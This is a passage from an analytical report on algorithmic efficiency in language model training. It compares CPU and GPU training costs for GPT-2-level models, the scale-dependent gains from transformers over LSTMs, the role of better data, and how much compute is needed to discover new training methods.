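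That saving means the FLOP needed to reach GPT-2's score halved every 15 to 19 months. This is about half the speed of the general trend Ho and colleagues found for language models, so someone waiting to train a small model on a CPU may wait longer than that trend suggests.

### Optimisations that run out

FlashAttention is an example of an optimisation for particular hardware. Attention produces a large table of scores, one for each pair of tokens. A simple program writes the table to the GPU's main memory and then reads it back. FlashAttention gets the same result but avoids most of this traffic by processing the table in tiles, as programs for matrix multiplication do. According to Byrnes, the original version made some training set-ups three times faster. nanochat uses the third version, written for the H100's generation of GPUs, and falls back on a more general program on other hardware.

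Such gains are limited. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so nanochat, at 50%, could at most double its speed on the same chips at the same precision. Using shorter numbers raises the chip's peak speed, but a number needs at least one bit, and the benefit may run out well before that. An H100's peak speed doubles with 8-bit numbers, but nanochat's second run, which used them for most of its matrix multiplication, took only 4% less time than the first. Each step was faster but improved the model slightly less.

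The gain also depends on how inefficient the original program was. Byrnes suggests that, on fixed hardware, optimisation might make a hasty first version 20 times faster, but a version that engineers have already worked on for months only about three times faster. The speedrun began with a well-optimised program, and Gundlach estimates that savings other than those in FLOP contributed only a factor of 1.1. In an analysis that METR cites, Parker Whitfill starts from GPT-2's original training and finds a 707-fold speed-up on fixed hardware. Since he also finds that FLOP efficiency improved only about 1.6- or 1.7-fold a year, a factor of roughly 20 must have come from better use of the chip.

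### Counting the same gain twice

Byrnes argues that people often count optimisations both as algorithmic progress and as hardware progress. Suppose a company trains at 60% utilisation and then buys three times as many chips. The extra communication between chips lowers utilisation to 40%, and the company's engineers restore it to 60%. The company now does three times as much useful arithmetic per second, but if it counts the new chips as a threefold gain in computation and the engineers' work as a 1.5-fold gain in algorithms, it will calculate a total gain of 4.5-fold.

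Low-precision training can lead to the same mistake. An H100's peak 8-bit throughput per dollar is about 12.6 times the TPU's peak 16-bit throughput per dollar. If someone used that ratio for hardware progress and then added a separate algorithmic gain for learning to train with 8-bit numbers, they would count the benefit of the 8-bit circuits twice.

Amodei guesses that algorithmic progress is fourfold a year, which would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes suspects that double counting inflates this guess, though some of his readers pointed out that Amodei may have meant only the current rate. Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model, while Amodei has led teams that do. But his argument about counting does not depend on that experience, and it matters for CPU users, who gain little from optimisations made for GPUs.

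### The same job on a CPU server

A server with two of Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P processors has a peak of 33 trillion FLOP/s with vector instructions and 524 trillion with its matrix engines. It is reasonable to assume 40% utilisation for the vector instructions, which is typical of large accelerator runs, but 20% is more realistic for the matrix engines. At those rates, the matrix engines would be eight times as fast as the vector instructions, within the range of 5.7 to 10 times that de Limas Santana and colleagues measured. The table compares the first nanochat run with GPT-2's original recipe, assuming GPT-2 made 12 passes through its training text.

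| | Vector instructions | Matrix engines |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 33 | 524 |
| Assumed utilisation | 40% | 20% |
| nanochat, 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 38 days | 4.8 days |
| GPT-2's recipe, 1.15 × 10²¹ FLOP | 2.8 years | 4.2 months |

Training nanochat would take nearly ten days if the matrix engines reached only 10% of their peak, and just over three days at 30%. The uncertainty about how many passes GPT-2 made over its training data matters as much, because the original recipe could take anywhere from 3.3 to 7 months with matrix engines.

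On the CPU server using only vector instructions, the 2019 recipe would take 2.8 years. Better algorithms and data cut that 27-fold, to 38 days, and the server's matrix engines cut it another eightfold. The algorithms and data therefore helped CPU users more than the matrix engines did. But they helped GPU users equally, and the eight H100s are still 38 times as fast as the CPU server with its matrix engines and 300 times as fast as the server without them. A single H100 would need about a day for the nanochat run.

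The difference in cost is smaller. Suppose the CPU server costs $50,000, about twice the list price of its processors, lasts four years in constant use, and draws 1.5 kilowatts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Owning and running it would cost about $1.58 an hour. Training nanochat would cost about $180 with matrix engines and $1,450 without them, which is 2.5 and 20 times the $73 cost on H100s. This comparison favours the CPU, because the GPU figure is a rental price that also covers the provider's staff, idle time and profit. Someone who already owns an underused server would pay only for electricity, about $17 with matrix engines.

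nanochat would need some adjustment to run well on CPUs. It uses 32-bit numbers there by default because, according to its documentation, CPUs lack low-precision matrix circuits, but Intel's server chips now have them. A user can select 16-bit numbers instead, but would still have to check that the program uses the matrix circuits efficiently. nanochat's CPU script trains a much smaller model for tens of minutes, and Karpathy warns that the results will be weak. The leaderboard includes only runs timed on eight H100s, so it has no CPU time to compare with these estimates.

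Training on an ordinary laptop is much slower. In a journal about speeding up GPT-2 training, Schwartz started with 650 tokens a second on a laptop for the 124-million-parameter version and reached 3 million on eight H100s. The laptop was doing about 0.5 trillion FLOP/s. At that rate, training nanochat would take nearly three years. A well-tuned program would be faster, but most people who want to train such a model at home would still rent a GPU for a day.

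Accelerators are therefore no longer necessary in practice for training a model as good as GPT-2. A university department or small company could train one on a single CPU server in under a week using its matrix engines, or in a little over a month without them. About 30 such servers could run even the 2019 recipe in roughly a month without matrix engines, if they lost little time exchanging results. But GPT-2 is a modest target, and Karpathy compares talking to a model of this level to talking to a kindergartener. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the scale of the largest models of 2025, would take one such server about 30,000 years even with its matrix engines.

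## The switch from LSTMs to transformers and gains that grow with scale

The computation needed to match GPT-2 has fallen more slowly than the general trend for language models. One explanation is that some new algorithms save little computation in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. The main example is the transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM in language modelling after 2017.

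### How the two designs read a text

An LSTM ("long short-term memory") is a recurrent network, which processes text one token at a time. It keeps a list of numbers, called its state, that summarises the text so far. At each step it combines the state with the next token, and filters called gates control how much of the old state to erase and how much new information to add. Because each state depends on the one before, the network cannot process the 500th token until it has finished the 499th.

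A transformer has no such state. Its attention step compares each token directly with all the earlier ones. In training, the whole text is already known, so a layer can process every position at once. A mask hides the later tokens, so the network still has to predict each token from those before it.

Suppose a batch contains 64 texts of 128 tokens each. A transformer layer can multiply its weights by all 8,192 tokens together. An LSTM has to apply its state weights in 128 successive steps, each with only 64 state vectors, one per text. It therefore reuses each weight much less per step, which leaves most of an accelerator's arithmetic circuits idle. The TPU also performed worst on recurrent networks in Google's 2017 tests.

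The transformer loses this advantage when it generates text one token at a time. Its key-value cache also grows with the length of the text, while an LSTM's state stays the same size.

### Measuring the gain at different scales

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, investigates the sources of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012–2023. It measures each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computation the older method needs to reach the same loss. An improvement is scale-dependent if its gain grows with the amount of computation used.

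The researchers began with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older version. The largest gain from a design change, 87%, came from normalising the numbers (keeping them in a suitable range) before each block of calculations instead of after it. A newer way of encoding each token's position gave 44%, a newer activation function 17%, and newer learning-rate schedules less than 5%.

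These gains overlap. Multiplying the separate estimates for four such changes gives a combined gain of about 3.5-fold, but a transformer with all four reversed needed only 1.33 times as much computation. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to a Model T engine, which might perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T.

They then trained transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million on the same web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 GPUs. To reach a loss of 5.3, which took a transformer about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation. At a lower loss, it needed 29 times as much. The old-style transformer improved with computation almost as fast as the modern one, so the gains from the four smaller changes depended little on scale.

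### Why one switch can look like continuing progress

The experiments produced these two curves, where L is the loss and C is the training computation in FLOP:

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The 1.9 is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computation, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The transformer's loss falls faster because its exponent is larger. Setting the two losses equal gives the ratio of the LSTM's computation to the transformer's:

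advantage ≈ 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.388,

where C is now the transformer's computation. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the advantage by 10^0.388, or about 2.4.

| Transformer's computation (FLOP) | Loss | LSTM's computation for the same loss | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 5.4 | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 6× |
| 10¹⁷ | 4.2 | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 37× |
| 10¹⁹ | 3.4 | 2 × 10²¹ | 220× |
| 10²¹ | 2.9 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,300× |

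The top row differs slightly from the measured 7.9 because the published exponents are rounded. The other rows are extrapolations.

If a laboratory had adopted this transformer in 2017 and never changed it, but trained each new model with 100 times as much computation as the last, its apparent algorithmic gain over LSTMs would have risen sixfold with each model. If computation grew 4.4-fold a year, the apparent gain would grow by 78% a year. Gundlach and colleagues, using their own trend for computation, calculate 63% a year for a series of mixture-of-experts transformers compared with LSTMs. The same series shows no growth when compared with ordinary transformers.

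It is less certain whether this effect explains Ho and colleagues' estimate. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* pointed out that the study's data included models from different years at various scales, so its equation should in principle separate better algorithms from more computation. If later models were no better for the same computation, the equation should show no progress. But the commenter added that later models in the data also tend to use more computation, which makes the effects of date and computation hard to separate. Anson Ho writes for Epoch AI that statistical methods like his tend to assume that gains do not depend on scale.

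### The tally for 2012–2023

The other change that Gundlach and colleagues found to depend strongly on scale is in how developers divide computation between model size and training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended using most additional computation to make models larger. In 2022, DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model showed that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate.

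At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the paper's budget for 2023, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, while the later rule of about 20 tokens per parameter gives 10 billion parameters and 210 billion tokens. By the paper's formula, switching to the later rule reduces the compute needed 3.7-fold at this scale but only 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly twice what nanochat used. Small users also benefit because a model a fifth of the size is much easier to run on a CPU.

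The next table splits the 22,000-fold gain. The shares are logarithmic because the factors multiply.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to an early transformer with Kaplan's balance | 352× | 59% |
| Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 13% |
| Improvements that do not depend on scale | 2.6× | 10% |
| Unexplained | 6.5× | 19% |

The explained part of the gain is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it. The unexplained part might come from better data, better tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens) or many small improvements.

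The exact total is very uncertain. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed at their measured values at 10¹⁶ FLOP. An earlier version of the calculation gave 6,930, which is still in the paper's abstract. Ho calls the extrapolation heroic because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, five orders of magnitude short of the scale to which it extends.

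The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because Gundlach and colleagues used a generic single-layer design that would have been available in 2012 and found very little earlier research on how to scale LSTMs. They also tested a two-layer version, but it performed worse at every size. Other studies they cite give mixed support. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers also improved faster with scale in speech recognition, but a 2022 translation study found little difference between transformers and partly recurrent designs.

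Some gains may depend more on scale than Gundlach and colleagues assume in their tally, which treats mixture-of-experts models as a constant twofold improvement. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 article, cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. The estimates differ, but the gain grew with computation in both studies.

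### Sorting improvements by the computation they need

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguished "compute-independent" advances, which help at every scale, from "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly at large scales. They estimated compute-equivalent gains from published results, then tested five techniques on GPT-2-style transformers with about 50 and 110 million parameters.

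Each model trained for 50,000 steps on web text. If a modified model reached the baseline's final loss after 25,000 steps, its gain was 2. A gain below 1 means the technique made training less efficient.

| Technique | Estimate from published results | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute-independent** | | | |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
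| Layer normalisation | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | – | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| **Compute-dependent** | | | |
| Multi-query attention | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Mixture of experts | 7–11 | – | – |
| Transformer | 20–50 | – | – |

Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. Multi-query attention shrinks the key-value cache, which helps mainly when the model generates text. FlashAttention cut training time on a GPU by about a fifth for the smaller model and a third for the larger, without reducing FLOP.

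The experiments are weak evidence for the classification. The larger model has only about twice as many parameters as the smaller, and neither of the compute-dependent techniques tested gave a gain above 1 at either size. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent techniques fell by almost half. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, better than the baseline's 3.542, so its gain should be at least 1 by the paper's own definition, but the paper gives 0.964.

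Sanderson and colleagues did not test the two techniques with the largest estimated gains, and they took their figure for the transformer from the 2017 paper that introduced it. On a translation task, the smaller transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and matched or beat an older system that had used 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a 23-fold saving. The larger transformer matched a group of networks that had used about 50 times as much compute as it did. Forethought reports that Gundlach and colleagues' curves imply a larger gain, about 91-fold, at the scale of that time.

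### How much reaches a small user

Using an earlier version of those curves, Forethought calculates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 for developers who kept increasing their computation, but only 155-fold for those who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. At these rates, the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every seven months and every 13 months, respectively.

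If the halving time were 13 months instead of eight, CPU users would have to wait longer than calculated earlier. Offsetting a 20-fold hardware gap would take 4.7 years instead of 2.9, and offsetting a 1,000-fold gap would take 10.8 years instead of 6.6.

Even these figures may be too optimistic about the future, because most of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers, which can happen only once. Someone reproducing a 2024 transformer on CPUs cannot save anything by replacing an LSTM. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, guesses that, apart from the transformer and its correct tuning, changes to the core learning algorithm have given less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. At that rate, offsetting a 20-fold gap would take more than 11 years. His guess excludes gains from better data, which also help CPU users.

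Small users have still benefited greatly from transformers. The two-processor Xeon server described earlier could perform about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a month with its matrix engines. A modern transformer trained with that much computation would, by the extrapolated curves, match an LSTM trained with about 800 times as much. At 10²³ FLOP, the multiplier would be about 8,000. A CPU user therefore has less computation and also a smaller multiplier on it, so frontier developers are further ahead than the hardware gap alone would suggest.

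Policymakers can draw different lessons from this. Sanderson and colleagues emphasise that compute-independent advances would continue even if governments froze the supply of computation, so restricting hardware could slow progress but not stop it. Forethought emphasises that a cap on the size of training runs would stay effective for longer than many people expect. One proposed treaty would set a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and assumes that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. If much of that historical fall depended on larger training runs, capabilities would improve more slowly under the cap. These conclusions are compatible, because progress could continue under restrictions but at a slower rate.

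### The case for data

The switch to transformers cannot explain the recent rapid savings, because nearly all the models involved, including those Mertens and colleagues studied, were already transformers. Ho, who credits better data with much of the progress, accepts that scale-dependent algorithms matter too. But he notes that models have improved over the past year without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains that depend on scale.

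He relies partly on Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), which cites laboratories' spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, two suppliers of labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and Millidge estimates that most of it came from large AI laboratories. This spending shows that the laboratories value better data, but not how much computation better data saves.

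Patel and Han (2026) tested this more directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose a published model design and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. On a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved efficiency 12-fold, while moving from the 2019 design to the 2025 design improved it 3.7-fold. Making both changes improved it about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. This is much less than the 44-fold expected if the two gains multiplied, so they overlap, like the components in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

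A gain of 1.57-fold a year means a halving time of about 18 months, which agrees with the nanochat comparison, also of small models.

Filtering training data may help small users more than large ones. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one can learn from almost anything. They also warn that strict filtering leaves less text, so a large model has to train on the same text repeatedly. Forethought cites a study that found filtering helps small training runs, but with enough computation it is best not to filter at all. A CPU user can download a filtered collection for free, although someone else may have used accelerators to produce it.

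Ho and colleagues (2024) measured how well models predict standard texts. Better training data does little to improve such predictions, so scale-dependent algorithms are a good candidate for explaining their result. Benchmark scores depend much more on the choice of training text, so better data and distillation probably explain more of the recent estimates based on benchmarks.

### Did transformers win because they suit GPUs?

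The transformer seems to fit Hooker's idea of a hardware lottery well, since it uses an accelerator much more fully than an LSTM does. Without GPUs, that advantage would be smaller, and researchers might have kept working on recurrent networks or on sparse methods like SLIDE.

But Gundlach and colleagues counted FLOP, not hours, so the transformer's better use of a GPU does not affect their result. The transformer did better because it learned more from each operation. Their fitted curves cross at about 10¹³ FLOP, which the laptop in the earlier GPT-2 example could perform in about 20 seconds. Above that point, a transformer would do better even on a CPU, unless it ran much less efficiently there than an LSTM.

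Researchers could probably also have discovered the transformer without GPUs. The smaller model in the 2017 paper took only about twice as much computation as Stanford's version of the YouTube experiment. Google's 16,000 CPU cores might have trained that model in about a week, if the work could be split among them as efficiently as in 2012. Without GPUs, researchers would have found it much harder to train the far larger transformers that followed, where the design's advantage is greatest.

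However, *ParaRNN* (2025) describes a way to train recurrent networks in parallel, by treating all the steps as one system of equations and improving an approximate solution for the whole text at once. The researchers used it to train adapted LSTMs and GRUs, a related design, with up to 7 billion parameters, and found them competitive in language modelling. They conclude that slow training had sidelined recurrent networks and that this problem can be overcome.

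This is difficult to reconcile with the extrapolated curves. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. According to the curves, an LSTM trained with that much computation should only match a transformer trained with about a 300th of it, so it would not be competitive. The networks in *ParaRNN* have newer components than the single-layer LSTMs of 2012, which may explain the difference. If so, much of the gap that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the transformer comes from years of other improvements that recurrent networks could also have used.

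On the blog Computer Architecture Today, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind describe a feedback loop in which chips favour methods based on matrix multiplication, those methods dominate research, and companies build chips even more specialised for them. They also give the opposing view that deep learning succeeded on merit, based on the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that the methods which make best use of growing computation eventually do best. They still worry that researchers may overlook methods that would need different hardware, such as fast feedforward networks, which replace a large matrix multiplication with a short series of branching decisions. CPUs handle branches well, so such methods might have received more attention in a world without GPUs.

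No experiment can rerun the past decade with different chips, and today's comparisons reflect the choices researchers made during it. Researchers have spent years learning how to train transformers, and poor settings can make a good method look bad. For a long time they believed that SGD, a simple way of updating parameters, was much worse for transformers than the more complicated Adam. A 2025 study that Gundlach and colleagues cite found that the difference was small with the right settings, including very small batches. Small batches keep a GPU less busy, so researchers had a practical reason not to try them.

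LSTMs might have undiscovered settings of this kind. Finding them would mean repeating the search at many scales, which Gundlach and colleagues consider computationally infeasible for much larger models.

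## Whether finding better algorithms itself needs accelerators

All the estimates so far of how long a CPU user must wait depend on algorithms continuing to improve at the same pace. But researchers found most of the recent improvements by running experiments on accelerators. If they need accelerators to find better algorithms, losing those chips would slow algorithmic progress as well as training, and CPU users could wait much longer than the offset formula predicts.

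### The experience-curve argument

In 2022, readers of an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, debated what would happen if something destroyed all the world's GPUs and kept destroying new ones. One participant thought this would only delay progress, since CPUs and algorithms both keep improving. Another replied that progress would become very slow.

The commenter replied that GPUs are about 20 times better than CPUs for deep learning, so at Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months, closing the gap would take more than five years even if nothing else changed. Evidence supports both numbers, and 20 is well within the range of measured gaps. The commenter also said that 16 months would be too short for CPU users because part of the gain came from better GPUs. This is a mistake, since Hernandez and Brown counted FLOP, which do not depend on a chip's speed.

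In manufacturing, an experience curve describes how the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. The commenter applied this idea to neural networks, arguing that people learn to train them efficiently largely through trial and error, so efficiency depends on how many networks have been trained, not how many years have passed. With only CPUs, people would train far fewer networks, so each halving of the compute needed for training would take longer.

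This is conjecture. The number of networks and the date have risen together, so it is hard to tell from the historical record which of them matters. Even if the curve is right, its consequences depend on investment. Suppose that the total number of networks ever trained doubles every year, and that losing GPUs cuts the rate of training to a twentieth. If the rate stays at that level, the next doubling takes 29 years. If training on CPUs then grows as fast as training on GPUs did, the next doubling takes 4.4 years, later ones approach one year again, and the field ends up about 4.3 years behind. Progress would therefore slow to the predicted crawl only if people stopped increasing their investment when results came more slowly.

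The commenter also expected CPUs to improve more slowly, because their designers would have to rely on slow experiments to learn what neural networks need. This has some historical support, since Intel announced its matrix engine in 2020, after networks trained on GPUs had created demand for it.

Finally, the commenter suggested that training a good image classifier must take some minimum amount of computation, and that progress might stall while training is still too expensive for anyone. Such a minimum surely exists, but it matters only if it is more than CPUs can handle. A CPU server can already train a classifier to AlexNet's accuracy in minutes, so the minimum for that task is low enough. Nobody knows what the minimum is for a frontier language model.

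### What 36 innovations cost to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the computation used to develop 36 pretraining innovations found in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the main stage of training on large amounts of text. For each innovation, Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, estimated the total FLOP used to train all the models in the original paper, including those trained only for comparison. Barnett also recorded the combined peak speed of the hardware where the paper gave enough detail.

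The experiments in the 2017 transformer paper, for example, ran on a machine with eight GPUs and a combined peak of 85 trillion FLOP/s. All the experiments together took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, slightly less than the first nanochat run.

Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of FLOP. Most of these are ways to divide a training run among many chips without changing the result, so a few training steps are enough to test them. But in two cases those steps required hardware equivalent to more than 1,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs. Among the other 27 innovations, the FLOP used grew about 2.5-fold a year. Hardware capacity grew about 2.1-fold a year, while computation per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold, so researchers were also spending more.

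Barnett then calculated that a legal cap on computation equal to GPT-2's training compute would have allowed about half of the innovations, as would a limit of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The full list makes both results look less secure. If GPT-2 took 1.15 × 10²¹ FLOP, 18 of the 36 innovations fit under the cap, but these include all nine that took almost no FLOP. Only a third of the other 27 fit. The hardware result covers only the 23 innovations with known hardware, of which 13 fit within eight H100s. The 13 with unknown hardware include ten of the 12 that took more than 10²² FLOP, so the most demanding research is largely missing from this result. However, researchers under a hardware cap could run their machines for longer, and Barnett expects they would also use them more carefully.

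A limit of eight H100s still allows accelerators. Matching their peak speed would take 15 of the two-processor Xeon servers described earlier if the servers use their matrix engines, or 240 if they use only vector instructions. These numbers rise to 38 and 300 after adjusting for the utilisation that nanochat achieved on GPUs and the lower utilisation assumed for CPUs. At $50,000 each, the servers would cost about $1.9 million or $15 million. A large company could afford either, but few university groups could.

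A group of CPU servers is better suited to research on algorithms than to a single large training run. A typical paper compares many small models, and each server can train a different one without exchanging results with the others.

### The experiments that papers leave out

Barnett's totals exclude failed attempts and early exploration that never reached a paper. They also exclude later work by others to confirm that a method still helps at scale. Studies of whole projects give some idea of how much is missing.

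López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, analysed the logs of 3,534 training runs behind Moshi, a speech model from the laboratory Kyutai. Excluding work on the language model that Moshi builds on, final training took less than 4% of the GPU time. The comparisons and safety analyses in the published paper took 11%, debugging and failed runs took almost 14%, and most of the rest went into trying out designs and settings. Barnett's method would count only the final training and the published comparisons, about 15% of the total, so the project used nearly seven times as much GPU time as the method would count.

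Original work also took much more computation, relative to final training, than familiar work did. The whole project for the main speech model took about 40 times as much computation as the model's final training, compared with only 6.5 times for the fairly standard language model.

Other projects show a similar pattern. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that experiments and failed runs took 82% of the GPU-hours spent on training and developing Olmo 3, a family of open language models. For pretraining, the stage that Barnett studied, the share was 68.5%. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that final runs took only 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. This implies that total spending was about four to ten times the cost of the final runs, compared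 with the 1.2 to 4 times estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024). But the company figures are broader because they include generating artificial training data and training models that were never released.

The next table shows how many of Barnett's 27 computation-heavy innovations each set of hardware could have produced if it spent a year on each one. The last column applies Moshi's sevenfold correction to all 27, which is only a rough adjustment.

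| Hardware running for a year | FLOP | Within reach, published experiments only | Within reach at seven times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One CPU server, vector instructions | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 6 | 4 |
| One CPU server, matrix engines | 3.3 × 10²¹ | 14 | 6 |
| Eight H100s, 38 CPU servers with matrix engines or 300 without | 1.25 × 10²³ | 23 | 16 |

Gundlach and colleagues attribute the most algorithmic progress to two changes, the transformer and DeepMind's Chinchilla rule, which balances model size against training text. The experiments behind them needed very different amounts of computation. One CPU server using its matrix engines could repeat the transformer paper's experiments in four and a half days. The Chinchilla experiments used about 10²³ FLOP and would take the same server 32 years. Experiments with little compute can also mislead, because some improvements barely show at small scale.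 A laboratory with only CPUs might have invented the transformer without learning how much its advantage grows with scale.

The published experiments behind the 27 innovations took about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, less than a quarter of what Meta used to train the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3. LineShine could do this computation in 11 days at the speed it reached on its Earth-observation model. Fugaku, which has no matrix engines, would take six weeks at 20% utilisation. With the sevenfold correction, the times become 11 weeks and about nine months.

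However, these 27 all succeeded. The correction covers failures within a successful project, but not projects that failed completely. If researchers tried a hundred ideas requiring similar compute for each one that Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 adopted, LineShine would need about 21 years to test them all. Nobody has counted the failures, and the experience-curve argument depends on them as well as the successes.

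Leading laboratories run far more experiments than the papers describe. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, only about a tenth of it on final training runs. At $2 per H100-hour, the other $4.5 billion would buy 2.25 billion hours. Even at 10% utilisation, that is about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 500 times the total for Barnett's 27 innovations.

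The estimate relies on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. Epoch AI also had to guess that OpenAI was spreading its research costs over two years. Heavy spending does not prove that the experiments were necessary, because a company with plenty of accelerators will run experiments of modest value that a laboratory with only CPUs would skip.

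CPU users can copy algorithms that others discovered on accelerators. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to save on experiments this way. MiniMax's figures fit that expectation, but Z.ai's do not. Epoch AI also doubts that borrowed ideas can make up for a tenfold difference in computation, partly because a follower still has to work out which ideas matter and then train a new model.

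### More researchers instead of more chips

A laboratory short of chips might compensate by hiring more researchers, who could choose ideas more carefully and design more informative experiments. In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and plenty of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits the results.

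Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages in that period. The more strongly a company responds to such a change by buying extra computation per employee, the more substitutable the two are. The equation is

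ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant,

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of computation. This gave σ = 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the best current models. Because those models keep growing, each experiment becomes more expensive even as computation gets cheaper. This version gave σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which compute and labour are perfect complements.

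Suppose a laboratory loses its accelerators and its research compute falls 20-fold. If compute and labour start with equal weight, the laboratory keeps 41% of its effective research effort with σ = 2.58, but only 5% with σ = 0.

The second version is less discouraging if everyone loses accelerators, because the best models would then shrink too. If training compute and research compute both fell 20-fold, a laboratory could run as many near-frontier experiments as before. The 5% figure applies to a laboratory or country that loses its chips while others keep building larger models.

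The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming a constant number of frontier experiments, which could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-authored, calls the findings inconclusive. It proposes that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of each.

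Research labour also increasingly depends on accelerators. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as reporting in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in October the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month. A laboratory that replaced experiments with this kind of labour would still need a great deal of computation.

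### How long the delay might have been

The early experiments were feasible on CPUs, at least for Google. The 16,000 cores it used for the YouTube network in 2012 could have run all the published experiments in the transformer paper in two to three months, if they could have divided the work as efficiently as they did for that network.

Few other organisations had so many cores, yet Barnett classes seven of the 36 innovations as academic. One is AdamW, which Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 both use to update their parameters. Its inventors used hardware with a combined peak of 329 trillion FLOP/s. Matching that would take ten of the 2025 Xeon servers without their matrix engines, or many more CPU servers from 2017.

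Barnett's growth rate for the computation behind new innovations, about 2.5-fold a year, gives a rough estimate of the delay. Researchers with a 20-fold disadvantage could have run experiments typical of about three years earlier. The lag would be just over one year with a threefold disadvantage and about four years with a 50-fold one.

The real delay could have been much longer, because these figures assume that spending would have grown just as fast without accelerators. Much of the money arrived after deep learning had succeeded on GPUs. But researchers might also have adapted, and Barnett suggests that scarcity could push them towards innovations that take less computation to develop and are more useful for smaller systems. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that researchers found algorithms that favour large training runs because they expected to have the computation for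 them.

The historical evidence supports the claim that finding modern algorithms using only CPUs would have taken at least a few years longer, but not that it would have been impossible. Accelerators are becoming more important to this research as experiments grow. If Barnett's trend continues, a typical computation-heavy innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP to develop, or eight years on the cluster of 38 CPU servers.

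## Frontier training on restricted and outdated chips

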